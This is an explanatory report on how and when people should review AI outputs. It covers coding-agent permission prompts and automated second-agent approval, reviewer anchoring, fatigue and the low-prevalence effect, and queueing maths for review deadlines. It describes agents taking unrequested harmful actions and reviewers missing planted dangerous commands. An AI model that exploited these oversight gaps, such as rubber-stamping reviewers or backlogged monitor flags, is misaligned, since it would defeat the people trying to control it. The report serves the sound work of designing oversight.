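Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. But a plan comes before the agent has done the work and explains what the individual commands are for, so reviewing it seems a better use of a person's attention than reviewing a command late in a long series.

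Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving actions before they ran to watching and stepping in. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents also tended to approve more of it over time.

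### What developers changed

Both companies responded by letting software answer most of the requests. In April 2026, OpenAI described a system in which a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions inside the company. The table adds the time a person would need at 20 seconds per review.

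| Who reviews | Actions out of 10,000 | Time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for every action | 10,000 | 56 hours |
| A person, for every action outside the sandbox | 720 | 4 hours |
| A person, only when the second agent refuses and Codex finds no alternative | 3 | 1 minute |

A person who has only three cases to review could spend ten minutes on each and still save hours. But no person sees the 713 actions that the second agent approved. The second agent refused about 90% of artificial test cases in which Codex went further than the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the second agent does not guarantee security.

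Auto mode, a similar system from Anthropic, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, on the grounds that users can review the edits later. It checks most other actions before they run. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

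Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode's automated checks happen before the action, but they aren't human review, so a law like SB 833 would have required more unless the exception applied. Anthropic's experiment is a serious argument against requiring human approval for every action, since a person who has clicked through 50 requests may stop almost nothing. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval for a few important actions, because it didn't test what people do when requests are rare.

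### Reviews after ten tool calls or five minutes

Long tasks create another problem because an agent can make important choices that don't appear in any permission request. For example, it might drop incomplete records from a dataset and so change a study's conclusion. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues proposed a way to bring such choices to the user's attention. Their method links each of the agent's decisions to evidence in its code and activity records. They added it to Codex with three kinds of review.

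| Review | When it happens | What the agent checks | What can reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Before the agent carries out a plan | Whether the plan leaves an important choice open | A question, before work that depends on the answer |
| Adjustment | Before the agent ends its response, if a tool failed or the approach changed | Whether the change needs more tests, disclosure or approval | An explanation or a request for approval |
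| Result | Before the agent ends its response, if it has carried out a plan, recorded a limitation, or passed 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of work | Whether the evidence supports its conclusion | A corrected or more cautious conclusion |

The agent does all three reviews itself. A person gets involved only if the agent asks a question or discloses a problem, so an issue that the agent misses doesn't reach a person.

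The limit of 10 calls or 5 minutes determines whether a review must happen before the agent ends its response. It doesn't interrupt the agent either, so the actions have already taken effect by the time of the review. The review can prevent a user from relying on a false result, but it can't stop the third tool call from deleting a database. Sun and colleagues made the limits adjustable but didn't test whether other values would work better.

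One test of how well models recognise decisions that a user should hear about used 100 samples from real coding sessions, half of which contained such a decision. The method raised the share that a model called GLM-5.3 caught from 46% to 54% and reduced its false alarm rate from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% but raised false alarms in 84% of the samples without such a decision, so users would probably learn to ignore its alerts. Across three models and three sets of samples, the method improved detection in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight.

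The researchers also ran Codex on five research tasks, once with the reviews and once without. It disclosed the main problem in all five runs with the reviews and none without. In one task, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without the reviews, Codex chose accuracy, which rose from 70% to 80% while recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the reviews, it asked the user, who also chose accuracy. Five tasks, each run once with the reviews and once without, are too few to show how often the reviews would have these effects.

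### An agent that changes a database

Suppose the housing office from the first section asks an agent to merge duplicate tenant records. The agent finds 600 pairs of records that share a surname and a date of birth. Twelve of the pairs are twins. If the agent merges those records, one twin in each pair may lose a rent subsidy at the next payment run, which starts at 6 p.m.

Here the harmful step is the choice of matching rule, and all the later commands depend on it. A caseworker who sees only a request to "merge 600 pairs" can't tell that anything is wrong. The request should show the rule and list the pairs whose other details differ, such as first names.

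The right review point for each step depends on whether the office has a backup.

| Step | Without a backup | With a tested backup |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records and list likely duplicates | Same-day review | Same-day review |
| Try the merge on a copy | Same-day review | Same-day review |
| Merge the live records | Approval first | Same-day review, before 6 p.m. |
| Delete the old records | Approval first | Same-day review, if the office keeps the backup until then |
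| Send tenants' data to an outside address-checking service | Approval first | Approval first |
| Email tenants or change their payments | Approval first | Approval first |

A caseworker can check merges and deletions afterwards because the backup makes them reversible. The backup can't undo sending an email or sharing a tenant's address with an outside company. It also stops being enough at 6 p.m., when incorrect records start to affect payments.

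A backup is less useful if restoring it destroys other work. Suppose the office makes the backup at 9 a.m. and staff enter 300 unrelated changes by 5 p.m. Restoring the whole database would erase those changes, and re-entering them at two minutes each would take ten hours. If the agent also records every merge, staff can reverse the 12 bad ones and leave everything else alone.

The agent shouldn't be able to change or delete the backup, and somebody should test the backup before the agent starts. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the file losses and leaks with a known outcome were unrecoverable. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so these shares probably overstate the usual damage, but they are a good reason not to assume that mistakes are reversible.

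The housing office could also leave the live data unchanged until the review is done. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and corrected the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual success rate with fewer interruptions. At the housing office, one review of the whole batch would replace hundreds of approval requests and still take place before any tenant's record changed.

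If the office merges the live records before the same-day review, it needs a rule for merges that go unreviewed. The software could reverse any merge that nobody has checked by 5 p.m. The duplicates would remain for another day, but no twin would miss a payment because a caseworker was too busy to check the merge.

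## Experiments on reviewers' time and the order of their judgement

Reviewing an output before it takes effect prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the error. In Anthropic's test, most of the paid testers failed to reject a dangerous command they saw before it ran. Other researchers have tested whether people catch more errors when they record their own judgement first, when they have more time, or when errors are more common.

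### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gave participants a number either before or after background information and then asked for an estimate. The average estimate lay 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% of the way when it came after the information.

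AI text can have the same effect. In *First Impressions* (2026), a shopping experiment, AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when they appeared before customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had about the same influence in either position. But neither experiment asked anyone to look for mistakes.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

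| How participants saw the AI's suggestion | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% |
| After deciding, waiting or clicking | 48% | 27% |
| Never | Not applicable | 49% |

The slower designs helped, but people who never saw the bad suggestion still did much better. The three slower designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

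In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis.

On findings that radiologists tend to agree about, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% against 96%. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups because the AI was usually right. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

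The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They seem to have anchored on their own first answers too, which made them less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad.

Whether answering first is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Answering first gains four percentage points when the AI is wrong and loses two when the AI is right. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If accepting an AI error is five times as harmful as wrongly overruling the AI, that threshold falls to about 9%. The differences in this small study are too uncertain to support exact thresholds, but the calculation shows why answering first could suit a weak system and not a strong one.

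*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a more recent trial of a strong system, randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either before or after assessing difficult cases themselves. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by about 9%.

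The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors had more to gain than lose from its advice. The researchers didn't plant mistakes in that advice, so the trial is weak evidence about how well doctors catch such mistakes.

In the same experiment, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem. A reviewer's first answer should therefore be recorded where the AI can't read it, or the AI's second opinion may partly repeat it.

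Other recent results are mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three ways of forcing people to think didn't reduce the AI's influence on their judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

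Together, the experiments give moderate support for having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output when the main danger is that they will accept its mistakes. They don't support this as a general way to make decisions more accurate.

### Time limits and minimum waits

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. For half the images in each round, they had a 10-second countdown.

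An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it.

The countdown seemed to make these mistakes worse. The experts' wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 without it, though 38 cases are too few to be sure. Some experts might also have changed their estimates after two weeks, even without any AI, and no group repeated the task alone to check this.

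A stronger result is that experts moved closer to the AI's advice when they were short of time. Their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means copying it. This often helped them. Under the countdown, their average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. A hurried reviewer may therefore benefit more from a good system but also be more exposed to its mistakes.

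People who use AI agents also cut back on checking when they are busy. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that, under time pressure, finishing the task mattered more than understanding how the AI had produced its output. They also adjusted their checking to the stakes and to their confidence in the AI, so some of the reduction was deliberate. At other times they didn't notice that they had stopped checking properly.

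A regulator might respond by setting a minimum time for each review. The closest test is Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait, but their participants waited before seeing the AI's suggestion and had only the meal to think about. If a rule kept an insurance denial on the screen for 30 seconds, the reviewer would already see the AI's answer while waiting. That could work less well, and the reviewer could also spend the time on something else.

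*Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives a reason not to treat a long review as proof of a careful one. Participants took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to accept more of the AI's wrong advice. This was only a trend, and the participants chose how long to take, so the result doesn't show that extra time caused the mistakes.

None of these experiments compared how many errors reviewers caught when given three, ten or twenty minutes for the same files. In the earlier staffing example, increasing the review time from three to twenty minutes raised the number of clinicians needed from 6 to 38. Insurers and regulators are therefore choosing review times with little evidence, although the choice greatly affects staffing costs.

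### Long sessions and long use

The clearest evidence of decline during a session is still Anthropic's test, in which people rejected far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests than early on. Fatigue is a likely cause, but people who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. A better test would give everyone the same number of cases and randomly place the dangerous one early or late.

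Reviewers may also come to trust a system more over months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first, but only 12% by the second year.

The radiologists might have agreed with the software more often because they became less careful, or because they learned that it was usually right. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled during the study, while diagnostic speed stayed stable. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists missed errors. A hospital could recheck a random sample of accepted flags each month to find out whether its radiologists were missing more mistakes as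 they agreed with the software more often.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in a 2005 paper on visual search. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), found that newly trained airport screeners missed rare targets too. When targets are rare, people probably stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one.

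*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in people who label data for AI systems. As targets became rarer, people missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of its experiments, people missed more than half the targets when only 10% of the items contained one.

Combining several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error, but it didn't reduce the misses in that case. This is because if three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently and the majority decides, the group misses about 57%. If any one of them can reject the output, the group misses only 17%, but it also rejects more good outputs. For rare and serious errors, it is therefore more useful to let a second or third reviewer reject an output alone than to have them vote.

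Because of the low-prevalence effect, reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as an AI system improves. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its reviewers miss 30% of them, so 30 errors get through. A better version makes only 10 errors, but the reviewers have grown used to good outputs and miss 60%. Only six errors get through, so the affected people are safer even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching errors. A company that advertises human review as its main safeguard would be relying on reviewers who catch four errors in 1,000 outputs.

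### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, as in the mammogram experiment mentioned in the first section. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the method, and Epocrates summarises the result. The table compares both experiments with Anthropic's.

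| Task | Reviewers | Planted errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 in 40 | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience |
| Edit replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | 4 in 18 | 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't deal with the errors adequately |
| Approve an agent's actions | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% rejected the dangerous command |

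Errors were common in the first two tests, so rarity can't explain why so many doctors missed them. Automation bias is a more likely cause. When the ratings were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best, but even they were right less than half the time. Reviewers might be even less alert to errors in real systems that are wrong less often, though those systems would also mislead them less often.

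Reviewers do much better on some tasks. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were common, and many were probably easy to see because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, but missing information is harder to notice. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-generated note.

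An organisation can also plant errors in everyday work, as some police departments can with Draft One. This lets a manager measure each reviewer's performance and might weaken the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare. If 1,000 outputs contain 10 real errors, adding 90 faulty outputs raises the share of errors from 1% to about 9%. Checking the extra outputs takes reviewers 15 hours at ten minutes each.

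A few planted errors are enough to find a reviewer who approves everything, but not to rank the others. If someone catches 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real mistakes, and software must remove any that the reviewer misses before the output takes effect. Without that step, the test could send a patient a dangerous reply.

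### Tutors and graders who review AI outputs

The October 2026 study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed chats between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. If each of the 159 students who used the assistant had one conversation a week, the required reviews would have covered about a quarter of the conversations.

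The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive. One said it felt "like a chore", and several doubted, with good reason, that their feedback changed anything. The researchers used it to change the assistant only once, in week nine. Tutors also disagreed about what counted as a good answer. One noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two chats.

In the last weeks, the researchers added several features to the reviewing software. Tutors could choose which chats to read, which made the work less tedious, and discuss difficult ones with each other. They could also message a student directly about an AI mistake, so a review done after the AI's output had taken effect could now help the affected student. Some tutors found this more satisfying, but they remained unsure whether their ordinary feedback mattered.

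The study didn't measure how many mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show that boredom made them worse at finding errors. Eight tutors on one course are also a small group. The study does identify a weakness that an organisation could easily fix by telling reviewers what happened after each correction.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of three people who knew the subject. Participants had 20 minutes to review an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found it frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

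The participants wanted a clear role, more information about how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other reviewers. The researchers didn't test whether any of these led people to catch more errors. But the reaction to 82 answers in 20 minutes suggests that a manager who can't provide more time should at least tell reviewers which cases to check first, so that each reviewer doesn't have to decide which ones to neglect.

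### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment appears to have given similar reviewers the same AI outputs and varied only the deadline. No experiment appears to have varied only whether the review happens before or after the output takes effect, and then measured the harm.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They checked its work either at several points during the task or only at the end. A mathematical model determined those points by balancing the time each check would take against the time needed to find and fix a mistake. Errors can accumulate quickly in such tasks, since an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes only about 35% of tasks without a mistake.

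Checking along the way reduced the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds. It cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants preferred it. However, the experiment changed the number of checks as well as their timing. It supports using early checks to save work, but because every mistake was harmless and fixable, it can't show how much harm they would prevent.

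An insurer could test deadlines directly by randomly giving clinicians 24 or 72 hours to review copies of old requests, with the same planted errors and the same number of minutes for each file. If both groups caught equally many errors, the shorter deadline would be better for patients. To compare review before a decision takes effect with review afterwards, researchers would also need to count the harms to people while they waited, such as missed treatment or lost income. They would probably have to use simulated cases for that, since few ethics boards would let an insurer randomly send unreviewed denials to patients.

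### Police, clinicians and control rooms

The results apply best to clinicians, because several experiments used practising doctors and realistic cases, but the doctors knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes. A countdown also differs from a full waiting room, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital can reasonably expect its clinicians to rely on AI advice when they are busy, but it can't assume that bad advice will overturn a correct judgement in 7% of cases, as it did in the experiment.

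The results are harder to apply to police reports. A radiologist can look at the X-ray again, while an officer has to check some facts against memory alone, so the order of work probably matters more for police. The case for recording the officer's account first therefore rests more on memory research than on the experiments with X-rays and meals.

For someone who checks police drafts or insurance denials, the rare event may be an AI error, so the low-prevalence effect would lead them to approve too much. In a control room that checks gun alerts, the rare event is a real gun, so a reviewer who has cancelled hundreds of alerts for umbrellas and chip bags may cancel a correct one too.

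Airport screening is the closest comparison. Trained screeners there have been found to miss rare targets, and school reviewers may do the same. A safety office could mix test images of real guns into its reviewers' alerts and record how many they confirm and how quickly. The test system would have to stop confirmed test alerts from reaching anyone outside the review team, including the police and the principal.

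## How to choose a review point and a deadline

No experiment has compared different deadlines for reviewing the same AI outputs, so a regulator setting a deadline has to weigh the harm from errors against the harm from delay, then consider how many reviewers are available. The table compares six outputs from the earlier sections, each under one rule or procedure. The AI Act's rule on face matches doesn't apply until December 2027, and most EU countries have not yet passed the rule on suspensions into law.

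| Output and rule | First harm if it is wrong | Cost of waiting | Review point | Review window | Lapse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police report, California | A prosecutor or court relies on a false statement | Small, unless someone is in custody | Before the officer signs | None | The draft never becomes the official report |
| Camera gun alert, Baltimore County | Armed police confront a student | Possibly lives, if the gun is real | Before the safety office notifies police | None, though the Kenwood review took about two minutes | None |
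| Face match, EU AI Act | Police arrest the wrong person | A suspect may get away, mainly in live searches | Before any action, by two people | None | The match stays unusable |
| Insurance denial, California | A patient goes without treatment | The patient waits longer for an answer | Before the denial | Five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | The request stays undecided |
| Driver's suspension, EU Platform Work Directive | The driver loses income | Passengers may overpay or be in danger | Before the suspension, and again on request | Two weeks for the review on request | The suspension stands |
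| Coding agent's command, with manual approval | The user loses or leaks data | The agent's work stops | Before the command runs | None | The command doesn't run |

All six rules require review before an AI output takes effect, at least on paper. They differ much more in how long the review may take. Only the insurance and platform rules set a deadline in hours or days, perhaps because a particular patient or driver is waiting for the answer and can complain. The police rule may have no such deadline because nobody outside the department is waiting for an officer to check a draft.

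Few of the lapse rules appear as such in the law. Most follow from other provisions, or from the lack of one.

### When reviewing first is worth the delay

Suppose a person will review every output anyway, and the only choice is whether that happens before or after the output takes effect. Errors that the reviewer misses do the same harm either way, so they don't affect the choice. Four quantities do:

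- p is the chance that the output is wrong.
- c is the share of errors that reviewers catch.
- H is the harm that a caught error does if the review comes only after effect.
- D is the cost of delaying a correct output.

Reviewing first prevents the harm H whenever the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, which is worth p × c × H per output on average. It also delays every correct output, at an average cost of (1 − p) × D. Delaying a wrong output costs nothing. Reviewing first is therefore better when

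p × c × H > (1 − p) × D

Suppose 95% of a system's gun alerts are false and reviewers catch 90% of the false ones. If sending armed police to a harmless student has a harm of 10, reviewing first prevents an average harm of 0.95 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.55, per alert. It also adds an average harm of 0.05 × D, where D is the harm of delaying the response to a real gun. Reviewing first is therefore better unless D exceeds 171, about 17 times the harm of sending armed police to a harmless student.

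A long delay could easily be that harmful if someone is shooting. But real alerts may be wrong even more often than the invented ones. In Baltimore County, where the software watches 9,500 cameras, The Banner reported that fewer than 1% of alerts required anyone to notify the police. If p is 0.99, reviewing first is the worse choice only when D exceeds 891. If careless reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the limit on D for the original alert would fall from 171 to about 26.

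The formula also leaves out real alerts that reviewers cancel. Let r be the share of real alerts they cancel, and M the harm from each such cancellation. The right side then becomes (1 − p) × [(1 − r) × D + r × M]. This assumes that police who had already arrived would find the gun even if reviewers later cancelled the alert.

If M is 5,000 and reviewers cancel 2% of real alerts, the largest acceptable D drops from 171 to about 72. If they cancel more than about 3.4%, reviewing first is the worse choice even if the review takes no time. With p at 0.99, that threshold rises to nearly 18%. A control room therefore needs to know how often its reviewers cancel real alerts at least as much as how fast they are. Because real guns are so rare, it can measure that cancellation rate only by testing the reviewers.

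The same test gives a clearer answer for driver suspensions. In the earlier example, two more days of dishonest detours cost passengers 100 euros, while a wrongful two-week suspension cost the driver 1,400. If reviewers catch 90% of mistakes, reviewing first is better whenever more than about 7% of the proposed suspensions are wrong. This no longer holds if waiting could expose a passenger to assault, because D is then far larger.

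The formula also supports treating insurance denials and approvals differently. For a denial, D is close to zero, so almost any error rate justifies reviewing first. For an approval, D is a delay in treatment and H is mostly money.

An ethical weakness of the formula is that it adds up harms to different people. The student whom police handcuff may not be someone a faster response would have protected. A legislature may reasonably refuse to trade one person's liberty for another's convenience, whatever the total.

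It also treats p as fixed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much a software security system may do without approval. Three of them, consequence, reversibility and time-criticality, roughly correspond to H and D. The fourth is verifiability, meaning whether an independent test can check the output. If an automatic test can do this reliably, a human check may add little. The fifth is adversarial exposure, meaning whether an attacker can influence the system's inputs. A low average error rate is poor protection if someone can cause errors on purpose.

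### How long each review should last

Both c and D depend on the length of the review. A longer review catches more errors, but each extra minute usually catches fewer than the last. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with review time until it reaches a floor, because some errors survive any amount of checking.

Suppose reviewers of the gun alert can catch at most 90% of false alarms, and each minute they catch half of the catchable ones that remain. Each minute of delay adds 20 units of harm if the gun is real. The table leaves out wrongly cancelled alerts.

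| Minutes of review | False alarms caught | Harm prevented per alert | Cost of delay per alert | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 68% | 6.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 79% | 7.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 84% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The third minute of review does barely more good than harm, and the fourth does more harm than good. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real curve for gun alerts, police drafts or insurance files. A control room could estimate its own curve by giving reviewers test images for different lengths of time.

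### Setting the limit from the first use

A review window should end before anyone other than the reviewer uses the output. A regulator can find the first use by following a few outputs through an organisation and noting who sees each one, including people who receive it informally. In a police department, the first use may be a probable cause statement that reaches a court before the full report is ready.

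The window also has to leave time for the result to reach whoever will act on it. If a judge reads statements at 9 a.m. and a correction takes an hour to reach the court, the officer has to finish checking by 8. Kenwood's reviewers finished in time, but the principal hadn't noticed their cancellation.

When an output has already taken effect, the review should finish before the next point at which the harm becomes harder to undo, such as the day a tenant's rent is due. A suspended driver loses money every day, so no particular day is an obvious deadline, and the platform should use the shortest review window it can staff.

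Naming the event in the rule is often better than converting it into hours. A rule that requires review "before any of the text goes to a court" protects both someone whose hearing is in six hours and someone whose hearing is in 40, while a 24-hour limit would come too late for the first. But if the event can't happen until the review is done, the rule gives the reviewer no reason to hurry. An officer could leave a draft report about a shoplifting incident unsigned for a month, forgetting more of the incident every week. A rule for police reports therefore needs both the event and a maximum number of hours.

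### Fixed hours and "without undue delay"

Laws often use flexible wording instead of a fixed time limit, or alongside one. One article of the Platform Work Directive does both. It requires a platform to explain an automated decision "without undue delay", with no outer limit, and to answer a request for review "without undue delay and in any event within two weeks".

A flexible standard suits cases that vary a lot. A platform can compare two photographs of a driver in minutes, but it may need days to reconstruct a disputed trip. However, nobody knows exactly when the platform has broken the rule until a court decides, and a driver who has lost a week's income is unlikely to sue over whether a five-day delay was undue.

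A fixed limit is easy to enforce because anyone can check it against a calendar, which is a big advantage for people without lawyers. But organisations may treat the limit as the normal time. If the law sets only a two-week limit, a platform has little reason to finish on day two.

The combined wording is the best of the three, provided someone enforces the duty to avoid undue delay. A platform that could have restored an account in ten minutes but took 13 days has met the two-week limit and probably still broken that duty. A regulator could detect this by asking for the distribution of review times. If most answers go out on days 12 to 14, however complex the case, the platform is probably using the limit as a target.

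The directive also requires penalties to reflect how long an infringement lasted, so a country could increase the fine with each further day of delay. Platforms must have enough staff for effective oversight, but the directive includes no method for determining how many are enough.

### How many reviewers a deadline needs

Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 items an hour, and 50 arrive. If arrivals and review times vary randomly, about 43% of the items will miss a five-minute limit, even though the reviewer has spare capacity on average.

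The share that misses the limit is

exp(−(60 − arrivals per hour) × hours allowed)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With 50 arrivals, the reviewer has spare capacity for 10 items an hour, and five minutes is one-twelfth of an hour. The result is exp(−10/12), or 0.43. With 30 arrivals, it is exp(−30/12), or about 8%.

Myers, in *CS 547 Lecture 13*, derives the formula from the number of items already waiting. A new item with four others ahead of it is finished only after five reviews. Myers works out how long a new item takes to be finished for every possible number of items ahead, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely that number is.

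| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time until an item is finished | Items that miss a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 1.1 minutes | 1% |
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 78% |

To meet the deadline 99% of the time, a lone reviewer has to sit idle for more than nine-tenths of the shift. A manager who notices this will be tempted to assign the reviewer other work, which would use up the spare time needed to meet the deadline.

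Sharing a queue is much more efficient. Adding a second reviewer to a queue that receives 50 items an hour cuts the proportion of items that miss the limit from 43% to about 1%.

The formula counts both the wait and the review. If a rule counted only the time until a reviewer opens the item, 36% of items would miss the limit instead of 43%. An organisation could therefore improve its figures by choosing that definition, without finishing any review sooner.

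*The M/M/1 system*, a set of lecture notes, lists the model's assumptions. Items arrive at random and independently of each other. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. One person reviews the items in order of arrival, and on average fewer arrive than that person can handle. According to the notes, real queues are never this simple, but the model captures most of what matters.

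Some real queues have shorter waits. In the example with 50 arrivals, the average wait before a review starts would fall from 5 minutes to 2.5 if every review took exactly one minute. Other queues have longer waits, especially if items arrive in bursts. For example, a storm that sends a crowd indoors with umbrellas might set off several false gun alerts at once.

AI can also make the queue less predictable. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI reduces the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, yet tasks wait longer unless the team is already fairly busy. Most AI drafts need only a quick check, but errors missed in that check return later as long repair jobs that delay other tasks. An insurer may therefore answer patients more slowly even if it reports a shorter average handling time.

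Surges matter most for AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure how long their staff take to review and fix a problem after an automated monitor has correctly flagged it. The agent can keep acting until the problem is fixed. If monitors flag hundreds of problems at once, a small team can't grow to handle them all, and the paper warns that a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences. A company should also report its slowest day, because an average over a quiet month would reveal little about how it handles a surge. A safer design would pause the flagged agent until someone has looked at it.

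If outputs arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) discusses fields where this could become permanent. When anyone can submit, AI lets submissions grow by a percentage each year, while hiring tends to add a roughly constant number of reviewers. If workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.

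Police reports and gun alerts probably won't grow like that, because their numbers depend on incidents and cameras. Insurance requests, appeals and complaints might, as more people use AI to write them. Naito proposes limiting how much enters the review queue. That would be hard to justify for a patient's appeal, so a regulator may have to let software approve more of the easy cases.

### What happens to an output that nobody reviews in time

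However many reviewers there are, some outputs will miss the deadline. The lapse rule then determines who pays for the backlog.

| Lapse rule | Who bears the cost | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is void | Whoever wanted it to take effect | Draft reports, face matches, notices that stop a benefit | Losing a correct and urgent output |
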